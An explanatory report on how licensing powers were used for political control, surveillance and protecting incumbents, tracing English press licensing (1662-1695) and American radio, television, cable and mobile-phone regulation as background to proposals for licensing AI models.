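# How governments have used technology licenses beyond their safety purpose

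## What a license does, and how it can serve other ends

A license is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Governments have required one to sell beer, drive a car, run a radio station, carry telephone calls, export encryption software (which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them) and, in seventeenth-century England, print a book. The officials who set up these systems usually cited safety, public order or national security. In some cases governments also used their licensing power to punish critics, gain access to private communications, or keep new companies out of a market. Governments, including those of the United States and China, have now begun to require companies to get permission before releasing AI models, or to press them to do so. Some legislators and AI executives want formal licenses, and their critics point to how officials used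 earlier ones.

### Permission before, punishment after

Most laws are enforced after someone breaks them. A shopkeeper can open without asking anyone, and if she sells spoiled meat, a prosecutor has to find out, bring a case and prove it. With licensing, legislators first make an activity illegal for everybody, then let an official lift the ban for particular people. *The Permit Power Revisited*, by the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016), defines a permit, its word for a license, as an agency's discretionary permission to do what the law otherwise prohibits, granted under a statute and open to review by the courts.

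A shop that needs a license to open stays closed while officials delay, whereas a shop that the government must prosecute to close stays open. A licensing official may therefore be able to keep a shop closed without ever writing a refusal that a court could examine.

Officials can do more than refuse or delay a license. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets the working rules for American federal agencies, "licensing" also includes renewing, revoking, suspending, limiting, amending and conditioning a license. A license condition is something the holder must do to obtain or keep the license. It may concern the licensed activity, such as a requirement that a radio station stay on its assigned frequency, or something unrelated. When a license expires, officials decide whether to renew it. By then the holder has usually bought equipment, hired staff and found customers, so officials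 can put the holder under heavy pressure just by threatening not to renew.

Legislators and judges have limited these tools. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency must give the license holder written notice of its grounds and a chance to correct the problem before revoking a license. A license for a continuing activity also stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal request. The notice rule does not apply to willful violations or to cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise." The second exception is wide because safety is so often the reason for requiring a license. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on *Bell v. Burson*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about Georgia drivers' licenses, to argue that the Constitution might also lead a court to require a hearing on fault before the government ends a license, even one for an AI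 company.

An official's power also depends on the type of license. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit, the applicant files papers, the agency reviews them and negotiates terms, and the activity stays "prohibited until permitted." Under a general permit, the agency publishes terms for a whole class of activity, and anyone who meets them may go ahead, sometimes without telling the agency. The activity is "permitted until prohibited." When a general permit doesn't require reporting, officials don't know who is doing what, and so whom they could single out. Biber and Ruhl consider this partly a drawback because it hampers enforcement, but it also offers protection against political misuse.

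They advise using specific permits where the possible harm is large and varies a great deal between applicants. This is sensible, but it means officials have the most discretion over, and the most information about, the activities with the best safety case for individual licensing.

### The usual reasons, and export controls

One standard reason for licensing is to prevent interference. Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same town drown each other out, so somebody has to assign frequencies. An older reason is danger to others. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio and telephone regulator, from 2013 to 2017, recalls in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that the English Parliament required licenses for alehouses in 1552 to control "abuses and disorders." The case for checking beforehand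 is strongest where punishment afterward comes too late, as with a car crash, which a fine cannot undo.

National security, the third common reason, is behind most export controls, which require a license to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. They follow the same pattern as an alehouse license, except that the danger lies in what a foreign buyer might do with the product. The lists cover weapons as well as goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) calls "dual-use".

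The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the government to restrict exports only as far as necessary, and only after weighing the effect on the economy. The grounds for restriction include keeping other countries from gaining military strength that would harm American security, and furthering American foreign policy. The second ground is much looser than the first, and officials can use it to justify a great many refusals. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, a relatively small percentage of the exports under its rules need a license application. Many products are not on the control list, many others need a license only for certain countries, and exceptions cover more. Most exporters can therefore sell abroad unless a rule prohibits it. But if a company's main product is on the list, the government decides sale by sale or country by country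 whether the company can sell it abroad.

### Three uses beyond the purpose

Political control is the use of a license to reward, punish or shape speech or political conduct. In the early 1930s the Los Angeles preacher Bob Shuler, whose broadcasts had helped drive local politicians from office, lost his radio station when federal officials declined to renew its license. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, conclude that the renewal hearing was fundamentally political.

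A government uses a license for surveillance when it uses the license to obtain private communications, or information about people, that the license's stated purpose does not require. In 1996 the American government offered companies permission to export stronger encryption if they committed to key recovery, an arrangement that lets the government obtain the key to encrypted messages. Some information gathering is part of licensing, and it becomes a problem when officials want the information for some other reason. Biber and Ruhl list information gathering among the advantages of specific permits, because an agency that reads many applications learns where the harms are.

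Incumbent protection is the use of licensing to shield established companies from new competitors. According to Samples and Matzko, the early American radio regulator favored well-funded affiliates of the new national networks over independent stations while it worked to reduce the total number of licenses. Wheeler concluded that radio licenses had come to protect the business interests of the companies lucky enough to hold one. He was arguing against AI licensing at the time, so he had a reason to stress the failures, but he also had firsthand experience of running the system.

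Licensing can benefit incumbents even when nobody intends it to. Biber and Ruhl point out that small applicants spend nearly as much on legal fees and paperwork as large ones. Renewing a license is also easier than applying for the first time, because the holder has already collected the information and learned the procedure.

In the 1990s the legal scholar Richard Epstein called the permit power "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power" and permits in practice a "racket." In the original 2014 version of *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl agreed that the power is vast and ripe for abuse, but thought the rest of his critique a caricature. They argued that careful use of general permits would answer many of his worries. The two sides disagree about whether abuse is inherent in the power to grant permission or results from particular ways of designing it, and only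 the record of actual licensing systems can help settle that.

Reading the record takes care, because a refusal looks the same on paper whatever the motive. Four questions separate the cases:

1. What purpose did the law's sponsors state, in the text or in public?
2. What did officials then use the power for?
3. What evidence connects the two?
4. Did officials hide the later use, arrive at it by accident, or intend it from the start?

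Drift is the use of a licensing power for a purpose other than the one given when it was created. A legislature that openly creates a license to silence its opponents is exercising political control, but this is not drift. Most accusations fail on the question of motive. When a critic of the government loses a license, the timing alone shows very little, because the critic may also have broken the rules. Internal documents are the best evidence of motive. Court findings are also useful, although a court may have considered only whether the official followed the procedure. Statistics can show that an agency favored one group of applicants over many decisions, but they can't explain any single decision.

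### English printing, 1662 to 1695

The English system for licensing books is old and well documented enough to test the four questions on. Parliament passed the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* two years after the monarchy was restored following civil war and republican rule. Its sponsors stated their purpose openly in the preamble, which is about "heretical schismatical blasphemous seditious and treasonable" books and the disaffection they raised against the king. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley 2008) records that, while the bill was in committee, Charles II had his Secretary of State tell the Commons that too much liberty of the press had been a great cause of the recent rebellion.

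A printer with a new book first had to enter it in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. He then took a written copy to the licenser for its subject. Senior judges and the Lord Chancellor handled law books, a Secretary of State handled history and affairs of state, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London handled nearly everything else, including medicine and philosophy. The licenser certified that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners. He kept a copy so that nobody could alter the text afterward, and the printer had to put the license at the front of the book. If the licenser asked, the printer also had to name the author.

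Parliament added controls on the printing trade. It cut the number of master printers to twenty, not counting the king's and the universities' printers, and limited most of them to two presses. Each had to post a £300 bond against printing anything unlicensed. The king's messengers, with a warrant, or the heads of the Stationers' Company, with a constable, could search houses and shops whenever they chose. A first offense barred a printer from the trade for three years, and a second barred him for life.

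Parliament had announced the censorship and the searches, so by the four questions they were not drift. The protection of the Stationers is harder to classify. The preamble presents "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses" as the surest defense against sedition, so Parliament introduced the limit on competition as a security measure. The trade already knew that such arguments were useful. Deazley describes a group of printers who, in November 1660, resented the booksellers' hold over the Stationers' Company and asked the king for a company of their own, calling it the only means of preventing seditious and heretical books. They failed, and the Stationers kept their position. The Act also confirmed exclusive rights to print particular books, including Latin classics, where exclusivity did nothing for public order.

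On this evidence, the licensing system protected incumbents from the start, and security was the reason given for part of that protection. The complaint closest to describing a drift in purpose came in 1695, when the House of Commons objected that members of the Company could use the register to claim titles that belonged to others. The Commons also complained of heavy penalties in matters "wherein neither Church nor State is any ways concerned."

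These objections come from people trying to end the law, and Deazley traces much of their argument to the philosopher John Locke. As a book buyer, Locke had written to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons, to complain about the Company's monopoly of classical authors and its expensive, badly printed editions. Clarke then presented the objections to the House. The monopoly and the cap on printers are plain from the statute, but the evidence of how badly the Company overcharged rests more on the word of its critics.

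Several of the Commons' eighteen objections would apply to a license of any period. The Act did not fix the licenser's fee, which members said had led to great oppression. It set no deadline for inspecting imported books, so an importer could be ruined while his stock rotted at the customs house. It banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and the Commons observed that if the Catholic James II had kept his throne, the censors would have applied it to books against Catholicism.

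The Act ended because its last section was an expiry clause, a provision that ends a legal power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The first term was two years. Parliament renewed the Act in 1664 and 1665, let it lapse in 1679 and revived it in 1685. In early 1695 a Commons committee recommended keeping it, the full House disagreed, and the House of Lords put it back into the bill. The Commons sent its objections on April 17, the Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May. Repeal would have needed a majority in both houses, but the expiry clause let the Commons end the Act by declining to renew it. As Deazley stresses, the Commons' reasons had much more to do with trade than with free speech.

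Locke also made the free-speech argument. Free Speech History's *1695* quotes him asking why a man should not print whatever he would speak, and answer for it afterward if he broke the law. He called the alternative "gagging a man, for fear he should talk heresy or sedition." Lawyers now call a rule that forbids publication without permission a prior restraint, as distinct from punishment afterward. The jurist William Blackstone gave this distinction its classic form in the 1760s. In the passage quoted in *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*, he says that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications," and that a writer who publishes something criminal must still take the consequences. After licensing ended in 1695, English writers could still be prosecuted for seditious libel, and Blackstone held that truth was no defense.

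American courts later became especially hostile to prior restraint. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, an American government body, explains in *Freedom of Expression in the United States* that the Supreme Court applies a heavy presumption that any such system is unconstitutional. But the protection has a gap at renewal, because an official who refuses to renew a license over what the holder has already published can call the refusal a judgment on past conduct. Shuler's lawyers relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but by Samples and Matzko's account the appeals court answered that censorship meant only restraint in advance.

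## American radio, 1912 to 1934: from preventing interference to judging programs

American radio officials had no power to review programs in advance, as English licensers had reviewed books, and in 1927 Congress expressly forbade them to censor. Yet by 1932 they had refused to renew some stations' licenses because of what the owners said on the air, forcing the stations to close, and the courts had approved. The officials acted under a law that Congress had passed when stations were interfering with each other's signals.

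### A license for every applicant

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the *Titanic* sank, when radio meant Morse code between ships, shore stations and the navy. The Act, which Kahn (1984) reprints in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, is largely about keeping distress calls audible. Every station had to stop sending when it heard one. In crowded ports, private stations that interfered with the navy had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. The heaviest penalty, up to five years in prison, was for faking a distress call. Stations needed a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, but Congress wrote the technical rules into the Act and gave the Secretary almost no say over who got a license.

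Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations, nearly all on a single wavelength. Herbert Hoover, Secretary of Commerce from 1921, tried to limit their number. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923) a federal appeals court ruled that he had to license every qualified applicant, although he could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference. He opened about 70 channels, the broadcasters cooperated, and the arrangement worked reasonably well for two years. By November 1925 the band was full again, and Hoover stopped licensing new stations despite the ruling.

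Licenses already had a price by then because channels were running short. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 1990) describes a brisk trade in stations, in which the Commerce Department routinely transferred the license to whoever bought the equipment. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a station in 1924 for $50,000. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license in January 1926, the department replied that every frequency was taken. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the federation would have to pay $250,000 to get on the air. Hoover was thus protecting existing stations before any statute let him refuse an applicant.

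The system collapsed in April 1926, when a federal court ruled that Hoover could not hold a station to a channel or a schedule. The Zenith Radio Corporation had put its Chicago station on a wavelength he had not assigned to it. Hoover asked the Justice Department what powers he still had. The Acting Attorney General, William Donovan, answered on July 8 that broadcasters needed a license but that Hoover had to issue one on request. Donovan also found that Hoover had no general authority to set a station's wavelength, hours or power, or to put an end date on its license. Hoover did not appeal the Zenith ruling and stopped policing the band. Kahn counts about 200 new stations soon afterward, while older ones switched frequencies and raised their power at will.

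### The Radio Act of 1927

President Coolidge signed a new Radio Act on February 23, 1927. The act created the Federal Radio Commission (FRC), with five members from five different regions and no more than three from one party. It required the FRC to grant or renew a license if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." Congress borrowed that phrase from public utility law and did not define it. A broadcasting license could last at most three years and did not give its holder ownership of the frequency. If the FRC was inclined to refuse an application, the applicant could have a hearing and then appeal to a federal court in Washington.

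Section 29 of the Act denied the licensing authority "the power of censorship" and barred any rule that would interfere with free speech by radio. It also banned obscene, indecent or profane language on the air. Other parts of the Act gave the FRC further reasons to look at programs. They let it prescribe the nature of each station's service and ask about an applicant's character and the station's purposes. They also required a station that gave time to one candidate for office to offer the same to the candidate's rivals.

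Congress gave the FRC full licensing power for only a year, after which most of that power was to pass to the Secretary of Commerce. It then extended the arrangement repeatedly until 1934. Stations would still have needed licenses if Congress had let the FRC's term run out, unlike English printers, who no longer needed them after their licensing law expired in 1695.

Interference was the public reason for the Act, but some of its authors said openly that they wanted more. Hoover had told the 1925 radio conference that preventing interference and deciding who should use the channels were separate problems, and that no single official should settle the second. Senator Clarence Dill, the Act's main author in the Senate, wrote in an article published the month the Act became law that the chaos would be "righted as a matter of business" and that the government should keep out anyone who did not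 "promise to be good and well-behaved" (quoted in Hazlett). Judging stations by their behavior was therefore at least partly intended. But broadcasters who read section 29 had good reason to think that their opinions would not count against them.

### Sorting the stations

On May 25, 1928, the FRC issued General Order 32, notifying 164 of the country's roughly 600 stations that it had read their applications and had not found that renewing their licenses would serve the public interest. Each had to make "an affirmative showing" that it deserved its license, at hearings in Washington in July. More than half of the 164 were in the Midwest, many of them around Chicago. None were in the FRC's southern region, which ran from North Carolina to Texas and had few stations. By Kahn's count, the country had 62 fewer broadcasters afterward, and fewer than half of the 164 came through without a cut in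 transmitting power, a forced merger or probation.

The FRC deleted 36 of the stations because nobody presented a case for them. Most of the stations it removed were small and poorly financed, and for a station in Minnesota or Iowa the trip to Washington may have cost more than the license was worth. Because the stations bore the burden of proof, the FRC never had to show that they had done anything wrong.

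In August the FRC published its reasons. It declined to define the public interest standard but listed the factors it had weighed. Some were technical, such as whether a station could hold its frequency, and others concerned programs. The FRC had a low opinion of city stations that mainly played phonograph records, which listeners could buy for themselves, and of advertising that quoted prices. It warned rival broadcasters who spent their airtime abusing each other. It also claimed the right to consider an applicant's character, finances and past record. Because more people wanted to broadcast than the band could hold, it judged stations against each other, so a station that gave decent service could still lose its place to one that gave better service.

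At night radio signals traveled hundreds of miles, and engineers did not yet have directional antennas. The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) responded with General Order 40, which took effect on November 11, 1928. A trade magazine's survey that December found reception much improved. The order covered 96 frequencies, six of which went to Canada. Forty of the remaining 90 became clear channels, eight for each region. On each of these, a single main station could usually be heard over great distances, in most cases broadcasting at 50,000 watts. Another 44 were regional, with several stations on each and limits of 1,000 or 5,000 watts. The last six were local, with a limit of 100 watts, and the FRC put 53 American stations on one of them.

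A station's prospects depended heavily on its class, and stations run for a cause or a college generally fared badly. Hazlett cites figures showing that the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927, about 13 percent of all stations, to 43 in 1933, about 7 percent. The FRC gave nearly all educational stations part-time assignments, often in the daytime, when adults who might have taken a course were at work. The decline also had other causes. The Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities by the end of 1924, so many had given up before the FRC existed, and the Depression hurt college budgets after 1929. But a college that could broadcast only in the daytime had little reason to keep paying for a transmitter.

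The Chicago Federation of Labor, which had gone on the air in 1926 despite Hoover's refusal, became a secondary user of a clear channel whose main station was in Seattle. The Moody Bible Institute's Chicago station got the same status on a channel assigned to Charlotte, North Carolina. Many commercial stations also became secondary users, so these two assignments alone do not show bias.

The better evidence is the FRC's own explanation, in a 1929 decision known as the Great Lakes statement. It reasoned that a station must serve the whole listening public in its area, with a balanced mix of music, news, religion, education and discussion, because the band had no room for "every school of thought, religious, political, social, and economic" to have its own station. The FRC called such stations "propaganda stations," adding that it meant no insult. It wrote that if it were starting afresh, it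 would not license one, at least not on a clear channel of its own. Since some already existed and had loyal listeners, it would give them "less desirable positions" where it could.

This rule treated all creeds alike but favored commerce over them. The FRC said that nobody should hold a license to further private interests, but it made an exception for advertising because advertising paid for the programs. A church could buy or ask for time on a commercial station, and complain to the FRC if the station refused. That gave the commercial owner first say over which opinions were broadcast.

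### Brinkley and Shuler

John R. Brinkley of Milford, Kansas, was famous for implanting goat glands in men as a cure for impotence. On his station, KFKB, he ran a program, the "Medical Question Box," in which he read listeners' letters aloud, diagnosed the writers and prescribed remedies by number. Druggists in his association filled the prescriptions and paid him for the sales. In one broadcast he decided that a patient he had never seen probably had gallstones, corrected this to kidney stones, and prescribed three of his numbered remedies. In 1930 the FRC refused to renew KFKB's license, finding that the practice endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station for his own benefit.

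Brinkley appealed, arguing that this was censorship. The appeals court ruled against him in February 1931, in *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission*. It said that because frequencies were limited, the FRC had to consider the character and quality of each station's service. The court considered past conduct the best evidence of future service, and quoted the Gospel of Matthew, "By their fruits ye shall know them." It reasoned that the FRC had not examined any program before Brinkley broadcast it, and had only taken note of what he had done, "which is not censorship."

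This is Blackstone's idea of press freedom as freedom from restraint in advance, but without his condition that any later punishment be for a crime tried before a jury. Brinkley lost his station without being charged, under a standard that Congress had left undefined. The ruling was easy to accept because he was plainly a danger to his listeners. But Kansas had another remedy, which it used when it revoked his medical license the same year.

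Bob Shuler's case had much less to do with safety. His station, KGEF in Los Angeles, had been licensed since 1926 to Trinity Methodist Church, South, though the FRC concluded that Shuler controlled it. On air, he attacked politicians and police officials by name, accused some of crimes, criticized schools and libraries over evolution, and disparaged Jews and Catholics. When the station applied for renewal in 1930, the FRC's examiner thought some of the broadcasts "extremely indiscreet" but recommended approval. The commissioners overruled the examiner and refused to renew the license. They called Shuler's programs "sensational rather than instructive" and noted that courts had twice convicted him of trying to obstruct justice over the radio.

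In November 1932 the appeals court upheld the refusal, extending its reasoning in Brinkley's case. It held that Shuler could still say whatever he liked elsewhere, and answer for any slander, but had no right to keep using a channel of interstate commerce to say it. The judges worried about a broadcaster who could "inspire political distrust and civic discord," a concern that went well beyond medical fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A year earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota*, it had struck down an order closing a Minneapolis newspaper that made similar attacks on officials and Jews but, unlike a radio station, did not need a license.

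Samples and Matzko call the hearing fundamentally political. They are right about the grounds, because the commissioners and judges openly counted Shuler's attacks on officials against him. The published decisions do not settle whether the commissioners were doing a favor for the politicians he attacked. His two convictions gave the commissioners a reason that would have concerned a neutral regulator too.

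### Error, bargain or fear of monopoly

Historians and economists disagree about why Congress gave officials so much discretion when the immediate problem was interference. The economist Ronald Coase began the modern debate in a 1959 article. Judges had defended licensing by saying there were too few frequencies to go around, an argument the Supreme Court used again in 1969. Coase replied that almost everything is scarce. If one person grows wheat on a field while another uses it as a parking lot, they will also ruin each other's plans, and the usual solution is to give someone an exclusive right to the field that can be bought and sold. He concluded that Congress had misunderstood the problem and could have created similar rights to frequencies.

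Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but thinks his history is wrong. Congress knew about the trade in stations, because the Commerce Department's solicitor, Stephen Davis, had explained it at Senate hearings in early 1926. That fall a Chicago court put a version of Coase's solution into practice. The *Tribune*'s station, WGN, complained that a rival had moved to a nearby frequency and was interfering with its broadcasts. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson compared the right to a wavelength to rights in trade names and water. He held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. Three weeks later Congress made every license applicant waive any claim to own a wavelength.

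On this account the 1927 Act was a bargain in which large stations got protection from newcomers and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. The public interest standard made the exchange lawful. The best evidence is that the FRC refused to widen the broadcast band, which was an obvious remedy if officials simply wanted less crowding. The 1925 radio conference, dominated by the big broadcasters, had already voted down a proposal to make the band about 50 percent wider. The FRC rejected a wider band in April 1927, within weeks of starting work, on the grounds that listeners would have had to buy new sets. Hazlett answers that people could have kept listening to the old stations on their old radios.

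The timing is the weak point in Hazlett's account. By Kahn's account, negotiators from the two houses had proposed the waiver in early July 1926, four months before the Oak Leaves ruling, and both houses had already passed radio bills by then. The resolution was not signed until December because the session had ended. Charlotte Twight made a similar objection in 1998. Hazlett (1998) replied that her paper endorsed his account and that Oak Leaves "helped motivate" Congress, which is a more defensible claim. Fear of private ownership was real, but it predated the case. Representative Wallace White, the Act's main author in the House, said afterward that he had expected courts to award frequencies to whoever used them first.

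The broadcasters' position also seems to complicate the idea of a bargain. RCA, the leading radio company, and the National Association of Broadcasters supported White's bill, which left licensing with Hoover's department. But Congress largely adopted Dill's plan for an independent commission, which colleges and Hoover's opponents preferred.

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, take the speeches in Congress more seriously. They find that lawmakers repeatedly raised the fear that a few companies would control what Americans heard. Senator James Couzens pressed Davis on whether one buyer could acquire every station in Chicago, and Davis replied only that nobody had yet. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that a trust that bought every newspaper would still face new ones, but a trust that bought every station would face no new competitors because the number of channels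 was fixed. In this reading, Congress rejected a market in frequencies for the same reason it would reject a market in votes. The ban on foreign ownership fits this account better than the bargain theory, since it left incumbents with fewer potential buyers for their stations.

Speeches don't show how regulators acted, however, and Moss and Fein concede that policy favored commercial broadcasters over ideological and religious ones from the beginning. They suggest that regulators saw the networks as bland and therefore unlikely to tyrannize the airwaves. That may be so, but the agency feared concentrated control and still gave the best channels to network stations, which did not serve Congress's stated purpose very well.

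Coase's explanation is the weakest, because the hearings show that lawmakers understood the alternative. Jackson (2023) also argues, in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, that property rights would not have worked better than the Act, given the constraints officials faced. The other two accounts partly describe different people. Fear of monopoly explains a good deal of what Congress said and wrote in 1926, and the bargain explains more of what the FRC did from 1927 onward. Members of Congress also tried to influence the FRC, which had probably faced more congressional pressure than any comparable body, according to a 1932 Brookings Institution study. Dill rejected a suggestion that members should leave the FRC alone as they would a court.

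In 1934 Congress replaced the FRC with the Federal Communications Commission and re-enacted the 1927 Act's radio provisions. Hazlett (2014) treats this as key evidence of what Congress had wanted, since its members had by then watched the law operate for seven years. The re-enactment shows what they were willing to keep, though it can't prove what they intended in 1927. They kept the public interest standard and the clause against censorship. By then, the courts had ruled in the Brinkley and Shuler cases that refusing to renew a license over past broadcasts did not violate that clause.

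## How American licensing protected established companies

The FCC also had to fit new inventions into frequencies already in use. Anyone with a new service needed the commissioners to make room for it, and companies that stood to lose customers could argue against it. The commissioners usually had a reasonable concern about interference or local service and seldom set out to protect those companies. But while they studied the question, the existing businesses operated without new rivals. Critics of AI licensing expect it to benefit the largest laboratories in the same way.

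### Moving FM radio, 1945

Edwin Armstrong patented his form of frequency modulation, or FM, in 1933. AM stations carry sound by varying the strength of a radio wave, and receivers cannot separate the sound from static, which also varies in strength. FM varies the frequency of the wave instead, which removes most of the static. By the end of 1941 the FCC had authorized 67 commercial FM stations between 42 and 50 megahertz (MHz, millions of waves per second), and the public had bought 400,000 to 500,000 receivers. In June 1945 the commission moved FM to 88 MHz and above, which those receivers could not pick up.

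The technical reason was that the upper atmosphere sometimes reflects radio waves, so a station a thousand miles away can drown out a local one. In its decision, reprinted in NAB (1945), the FCC predicted 470 hours of one type of this interference at 53 MHz over the next sunspot cycle, or 2,650 hours if the cycle matched the worst on record. Most of those hours would fall within three years, when the interference would occur 2 to 10 percent of the time. The FCC expected none above 84 MHz. The commissioners added that they had a duty to rural listeners, who received the weakest signals.

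Armstrong and the main FM manufacturers disputed the forecast of sunspot interference. According to Slotten's *Rainbow in the Sky* (1996), Armstrong found a mistake in the work of Kenneth Norton, the engineer whose partly secret wartime data had persuaded the FCC. Norton had assumed that a signal from South America could reach the United States in one bounce, when it needed at least two. He admitted the error but stood by his conclusion. An industry panel had earlier voted 17 to 3 to leave FM where it was. In a 2026 discussion covered in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (2026), Hazlett called the sunspot argument a "nonsense theory." That seems too strong, because sunspot activity did reach a high peak in 1947, and Norton's opponents never denied that some interference would occur.

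Slotten found in archival research that RCA and its network, NBC, opposed moving FM to a new band, although Armstrong blamed RCA, which had invested in AM radio and television, for the move. CBS wanted it, mainly because CBS hoped to push television up to higher frequencies where its color system would fit. James Fly, the FCC chairman until late 1944, had forced NBC to sell one of its two networks, and he thought more room would help FM. The new band had space for 100 channels, compared with 40 in the old one.

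AM stations gained anyway, because their new FM competitors had to rebuild. Manufacturers that had not yet invested in FM also gained, as did television, which got most of the old FM band. In May 1945 the FCC planned to take more measurements before deciding, but the industry was eager to start postwar production and pressed for an immediate answer. The commissioners decided within three days of the final hearing.

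They played down the cost to listeners by pointing to a converter that would sell for about $10. At that price, adapting every old set would have cost $4 million to $5 million. The delay did more harm, but estimates of its length are imprecise. Armstrong put it at over two years, and Time's *Radio* reported fears of one to five. Hazlett (2024), in *Abolish the FCC*, says that FM was "stymied for decades," and its audience did not pass AM's until after 1979. The move can explain FM's early setback better than the thirty years that followed, because stations could broadcast in both bands until January 1949, and by 1950 an FCC commissioner was complaining that FM channels were going unused.

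### The television freeze, 1948 to 1952

In September 1948 the FCC stopped processing applications for new television stations because it had placed stations on the same channel too close together, and viewers between them were getting interference. The commissioners expected a pause of about six months, but they then also took up color television and the search for more channels, and the freeze lasted until April 1952. Until then, only 108 stations, all authorized before the freeze, could operate. Denver and Portland, Oregon, had none, while about 15 million households elsewhere bought sets.

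The new plan kept stations on the same channel at least 170 miles apart in the most crowded part of the country, and farther apart elsewhere. The FCC also tried to give as many towns as possible their own station, assigning about 2,000 channels to nearly 1,300 communities. The twelve existing channels, in the very high frequency (VHF) band, could not hold that many stations, so the FCC added seventy channels in the ultra high frequency (UHF) band, which existing sets could not receive.

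In 1945 the Federal Communications Commission called television's VHF channels temporary, to be used until the industry was ready to move to UHF. By 1952 millions of viewers and all 108 stations depended on those channels, and the commission kept them, although in 1945 it had been willing to make half a million FM sets obsolete by moving FM radio to new frequencies.

Viewers had to buy extra equipment to watch the new UHF stations, and many of the stations closed. Few cities had more than three VHF channels, which favored NBC and CBS and, to a lesser extent, ABC. The fourth network, DuMont, had proposed a plan with more VHF channels in the big cities. DuMont could not find enough stations to carry its programs and shut down in the mid-1950s. Congress required manufacturers to build UHF tuners into new sets starting in 1964.

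In 1980 the economist Harvey Levin estimated that about 80 percent of VHF stations' profits came from holding a scarce license, according to *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998). Such profits gave owners a strong reason to keep the number of stations down, and applicants a strong reason to fight for a license. The estimate does not measure what viewers lost by having fewer programs to watch.

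### Choosing among applicants

The government charged nothing for these licenses. When several qualified applicants wanted the same channel, the FCC held a comparative hearing, somewhat like a trial. Each applicant presented evidence on matters such as whether the owners lived locally and would run the station themselves, what other stations or newspapers they owned, and what programs they planned. A hearing examiner recommended a winner, and the commissioners decided who would best serve the public interest.

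The commissioners had no formula for weighing a local owner against a better program plan, so they could justify almost any choice. A winner paid only legal fees for a license and could later sell it. Applicants therefore had reason to spend heavily on lawyers and on influence. In 1958 Commissioner Richard Mack resigned after House investigators found that he had taken money from a lawyer friend who was helping one applicant for a Miami television channel.

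Defenders said the hearings benefited the public in a way a sale could not, because winners accepted obligations in return for a free license. Hazlett answers that the government could write any obligation into a license and then auction it. He also cites research that found little of the promised programming on the air. He thinks the hearings lasted because a license handed out by officials was less secure than one bought at auction, which kept the 1927 bargain going. The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial, though Congress's later decision to leave broadcasting out of the first auctions is consistent with it.

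### Cable television

Cable started in 1948 as a shared antenna for mountain towns that could not pick up broadcasts. In the 1960s cable companies began bringing in stations from distant cities. From 1966 the FCC required a cable company in any of the hundred largest television markets to show, at a hearing, that importing a distant station would serve the public interest. Few companies could afford to try, and cable stayed out of most big cities. The commission replaced the hearings in 1972 with fixed limits on the number of distant stations, and it also restricted the films and sports that cable companies could sell to subscribers.

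Because cable signals travel by wire, FCC commissioners worried less about interference than about cable taking viewers from local stations, especially the weak UHF stations they had licensed after the freeze. If those stations closed, people who could not get or afford cable would lose free local news. In 1968, the Supreme Court accepted this as a reason for the FCC to regulate cable.

The danger was plausible, but the commissioners had little evidence for it, and partly for that reason a federal appeals court struck down the film and sports rules in 1977. A 1979 FCC study concluded that lifting the limits on distant stations would do local broadcasters little harm. The commission dropped the limits in 1980, after city viewers had gone without those stations for more than a decade.

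In a discussion covered by Broadband Breakfast, the historian Kathryn Cramer Brownell said that Richard Nixon had favored looser cable rules because he wanted to weaken the commercial broadcasters.

Any dollar figure for the viewers' loss is uncertain, because nobody could observe what people in Chicago would have paid in 1970 for channels they couldn't buy. The economists who studied mobile telephones faced the same problem and used later demand to estimate the earlier loss.

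### Mobile telephones

An early mobile telephone system had one powerful transmitter, and each channel carried one call at a time across an area of up to 50 miles. Customers in New York could wait years for service. A cellular system divides the city into small cells with weak transmitters, so the same channel can carry other calls a few miles away. Switching equipment passes a moving caller from cell to cell. AT&T, which owned most of the country's local telephone companies, sent the FCC a technical description of a cellular system in December 1971. The first commercial system in the United States did not open until October 1983, in Chicago.

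Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* traces the dispute over mobile radio frequencies with help from people who worked on AT&T's side. AT&T wanted frequencies that the FCC had given to UHF television in 1958. When the FCC considered taking some back ten years later, broadcasters objected. Motorola, the main supplier of radio systems for private users such as taxi fleets, wanted much of the space for those systems. Small mobile carriers said AT&T would take over the whole business.

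The FCC set aside 64 MHz for cellular in 1970. In 1974 it cut this to 40 MHz, for one system per city run by the telephone company. In 1975 it opened that single license to any qualified carrier. In 1982 it settled on two systems per city with 20 MHz each, and reserved one for the local telephone company. AT&T estimated that the smaller allocations raised the cost per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the telephone.

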